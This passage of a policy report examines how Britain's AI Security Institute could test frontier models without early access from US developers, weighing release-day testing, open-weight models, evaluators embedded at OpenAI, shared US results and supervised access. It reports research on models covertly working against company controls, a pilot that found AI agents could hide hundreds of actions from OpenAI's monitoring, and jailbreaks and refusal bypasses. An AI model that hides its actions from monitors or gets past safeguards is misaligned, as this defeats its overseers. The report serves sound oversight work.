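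A better reply is that interrupted access is still valuable. Even if AISI had no access at all from 12 to 30 June and from 1 September to 11 October, which overstates the second interruption, it would have lost about 58 days, or 16% of the year. On the evidence of 2026, a strategy that expects AISI to see most models and prepares for the gaps looks reasonable, though it would be reckless to assume that AISI will see every model on time. However, the US government is most likely to restrict the most dangerous models, which are the ones AISI most needs to test.

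AISI also employs people who can build difficult tests, advise ministers and judge a company's claims, and they would still be useful if developers sent them no models before launch. McBride's criticism applies fully only to a strategy whose influence comes entirely from early access. Burnham's strategy relies partly on that access. He presents Britain as an "honest broker" on AI, and other countries listen to AISI partly because it has seen models that they have not.

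McBride's two years would end in September 2028, four months before the next American president takes office. A new administration might care less about keeping allied testers out or be even more protective of American technology, so Britain can't plan on either.

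## What can evaluators do without early access?

An institute that loses early access can still test models on release day, study open-weight ones or rely on other people's results. Each option preserves part of AISI's current work, but none lets a foreign government find out what an unreleased American model can do unless the developer or the US government helps.

### Testing on release day

An evaluator who waits for the launch can test the finished product, which early testers sometimes can't do. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, and that its own outside testing showed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not check this. AISI could still have tried the final version on launch day, as any user could.

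The released product's filters hide what the model could do without them, and they are getting stricter. thezvi reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its strongest safeguards yet and improved its protection against distillation. An evaluator who sends thousands of automated prompts can look much like a rival trying to copy the model, so this protection could also slow honest testing.

METR's record suggests that serious evaluators depend heavily on developers even after a model's launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past assessments and marks every test of a closed model as a partnership with the company. The tests METR did without company involvement were all of models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family.

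Waiting for the launch also delays the results. Testers may find a jailbreak within hours, as two of AISI's did with Fable 5, but a full evaluation takes much longer. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days and published its findings 18 days later. If an evaluation takes 28 days, about the 20 business days in the EU's code, customers use the model for four weeks before anyone outside the company has finished evaluating it. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days, so a report published after 28 days would have stayed current for about 41. No foreign institute could have bought Mythos 5.1 on launch day, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

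If the developer also supplied a version without classifiers on launch day, AISI could make most of its usual measurements a week or two late. An American policy that restricted only early access might still allow this, but the arrangement would depend on the developer's goodwill.

### Testing open-weight models

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without asking permission. They can retrain it, examine its internals and repeat a test months later on exactly the same model, because its maker can't change or withdraw a downloaded copy. Smaller institutes can afford these tests too. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The latter two are Chinese models.

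AISI published that study in July 2026 to measure how far the two Chinese models trailed the closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. From these results, AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months, though it treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

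The estimate covers only cyber abilities. AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. An earlier figure of four to eight months, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came from other organisations' data and is not a good baseline for judging whether the gap has narrowed.

An institute that could test only open-weight models would learn about advances in closed ones late. In June 2026 it would have watched the best open model keep pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stall. Anthropic's first Mythos model had finished all 32 steps two months before. If the lag is *L* months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every *T* months, the closed models are ahead by a factor of:

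2^(*L*/*T*)

If *T* is 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a four-month lag means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open models can, and a seven-month lag means tasks 2.8 times as long. The gap is probably even larger for models that companies have not yet released.

The lag can also change suddenly. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict when open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2 but did not catch up with the American leaders, according to The Decoder. AISI could calculate the lag only because it had also tested the closed models.

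Defenders would lose the time the lag now gives them to prepare. If AISI first sees a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, attackers already have it.

Evaluators learn almost nothing about the safeguards on closed models by testing open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on classifiers, monitoring and the power to ban users, and a developer can't impose any of these on a model that runs on someone else's computer. An open model can be trained to refuse, but its users can often train the refusals away. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. They can't tell from this whether asking again would work on Claude.

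### Private evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now see more of a developer's work than any foreign government is known to see. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the safety of AI models. OpenAI said in its announcement that the agreements also support its commitment to independent assessment under the White House accord.

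Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training has encouraged models to work covertly against the company's controls, whether models do this in tests or in internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will get relevant code, datasets, and records of training runs, and will be able to question versions of a model saved partway through training.

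METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It can sample saved versions of the model from that run and read the records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged, and it decides what to investigate within those limits. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough, and can use selected unreleased models to do so. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce also expects to study in 2027 how test results affect decisions to release a model.

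Goodfire will analyse the models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It may still be useful, but outsiders probably should not count it as an independent check.

With this kind of access, evaluators can answer questions that they couldn't answer with an early copy of the model. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that a better-behaved successor might be more worrying, because it could have learned to hide its misbehaviour from the company's monitors. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule this out, and couldn't do so with ordinary tests before release.

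OpenAI still controls much of what the evaluators see. It chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two public reports, though Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

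Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR's agreement is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen. The criticism is fair when judged against Altman's promise, but the access to training data and unfinished models is generous compared with what AISI is known to receive.

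A foreign government such as the UK's would gain only part of this. The first assessments concern how models behave during training and inside OpenAI, not whether a customer could use a model to attack a power station or make a pathogen, which is much of what AISI tests. The government would also have to wait for the published reports, since none of the evaluators is known to have permission to brief it privately.

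### Would an American ban catch Apollo?

Apollo probably doesn't offer Britain a way round American restrictions, because it is based in London and the June letter to Anthropic covered foreign companies as well as individuals. Apollo's British staff could not avoid such an order by working in San Francisco, because of the rule on deemed exports. Its American staff are not foreigners, but they might have to work for an American organisation to continue.

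Apollo's new access is also easier to restrict than AISI's ordinary tests because it includes source code, and export law applies more clearly to source code than to prompts.

So far nobody is known to have tried this. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a 9 July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that included pre-release versions. OpenAI had limited that model to government-approved partners only weeks earlier. OpenAI then signed its agreement with Apollo about two months after the White House reportedly asked it to hold new models back from AISI. American officials may see a private contractor differently from a foreign government, or may not have considered the question. Either way, Apollo could provide useful evidence when a restriction names only AISI, but probably not under a ban on all foreigners.

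### Relying on American results

Britain could let American agencies do the early testing and ask for their findings. Government testers have an advantage over private ones because they can draw on national security information, as the think tank CEPA notes. A US government test of whether a model could help build a weapon may therefore be better than anything Apollo or METR could run.

There are few published examples of sharing between institutes. The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024 and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. They tried Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from writing attacks. But Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, and there is no recent public example involving a closed American one. The American institute has also stopped publishing most of its own assessments.

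The US government could pass the scores from its classified tests of covered frontier models to the British government through intelligence channels, and may already do so. A score would help British officials decide how urgently to act. But without seeing the test, they would struggle to tell whether a low score meant a weak model or a poor test. The international network's first joint test showed that changing the instructions can alter a model's score considerably. AISI also couldn't publish a classified result, so hospitals and companies would get a general warning at best.

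### Testing under American supervision

If Washington's worry is that a model might leak from London, AISI could test it in the United States or in a secured facility under agreed rules. METR and another American non-profit, Redwood Research, have tried something similar. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Staff accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The researchers found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring.

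OpenAI received a 61-page report on this, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose those removals on their own. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. AISI would probably want better terms before it put its name to a result, and it might be unwilling to run sensitive government tests on a company's machines.

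RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, supported by Google, consulted 39 experts to try to work out which kinds of access need the most protection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates each kind of access against the ways someone could abuse it. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes an attack easier, and "low" means it contributes only a little. A dash means no rating is given.

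| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Harmful use | Accidental leaks | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
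| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, since a tester could remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor. Sending prompts is among the safest. The only risk rated "high" for prompting is jailbreaks, which are often what the developer wants the tester to find. A secured room can stop visitors from taking the weights, but it can't stop them from remembering a jailbreak.

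Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they considered private evaluators rather than governments. A government institute may have better security than a small non-profit, but foreign spies may also try harder to get into it. AISI can still use the matrix as a basis for negotiation, asking for prompts and log-probabilities under light rules and accepting a locked room for the weights. The matrix can't settle the legal problem, because British testers are still subject to export controls when they work in California.

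Louise Marie Hurel, who led that work, wants governments and companies to agree on common standards for access and publish them. Writing for RUSI after the June order, she argued that a government can easily pressure a company that negotiates alone, especially one it has just declared a supply-chain risk. She thinks a shared standard would help companies resist that pressure, though it would not remove it. She also objects to the phrase "trusted partner" because it describes a political status without specifying what access the partner gets. Published rules would let outsiders ask whether an American review needs 30 days or whether that was just the number both sides could accept.

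Hurel acknowledges that standards bodies move more slowly than governments acting in the name of national security. She therefore proposes working in stages. Governments and companies would first agree on common terms, what triggers a review, and what a trusted partner must do to qualify, and leave formal standards for later.

That would help with the delay, but even the first stage needs the White House to publish its criteria, which it declined to do in August. Companies and foreign institutes could start without waiting for the White House by agreeing on what each level of access includes and how to protect it. AISI would then at least have a standard offer to make the next time American officials said that sharing a model was unsafe.

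### Building a national model

Several governments and companies want their own models. RUSI reports that BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other partners announced in 2026 that they would design what they call Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. The European Commission has a package of measures to promote European-made AI tools and expand the computing infrastructure behind them. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. A national model may still be based on a foreign one, as in Singapore, whose national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

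According to the University of Surrey, Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that Britain can match the American developers, citing the capital, infrastructure and talent that the United States and China have already invested.

Testing even a very good British model would not show what American models can do, because a model's abilities depend on its data, its size and how its developer trained it. If the British model were six months behind the frontier, testing it would give the same late warning as testing an open-weight model, but building it would cost far more. It would also have its own safeguards, and testing those would not show how strong Anthropic's are.

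Building a national model could make British evaluators better at their work, because people who had trained a large model would know which records to ask a developer for and where problems tend to appear. It could also keep some public services running if Washington cut off access to American models. These are reasonable grounds for spending some money on a national model, but it would not be a substitute for testing.

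| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses | How Washington could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product on release day | Tests of the safeguards that customers get | Repairs before launch, abilities behind the filters, unreleased models | Keep the product inside the United States |
| Version without filters on release day | Most measurements of dangerous abilities | The head start, models that stay internal | Ask or order the developer to refuse |
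| Open-weight models | Full access, staff skills, knowledge of what anyone can download | Current news of closed models' abilities, any knowledge of their safeguards | Press allies to restrict Chinese models |
| Private evaluators inside OpenAI | Evidence from training and internal use | Choice of questions, control over publication, most tests of misuse | Bar foreign firms and staff |
| American results | Early findings, if Washington shares them | Independent checks, often publication | Classify or withhold them |
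| Testing under American supervision | Early and possibly deep access | AISI's own equipment, some control over evidence | Refuse permission |
| A national model | Training experience, some continuity of service | Direct knowledge of American models | Restrict chip exports |
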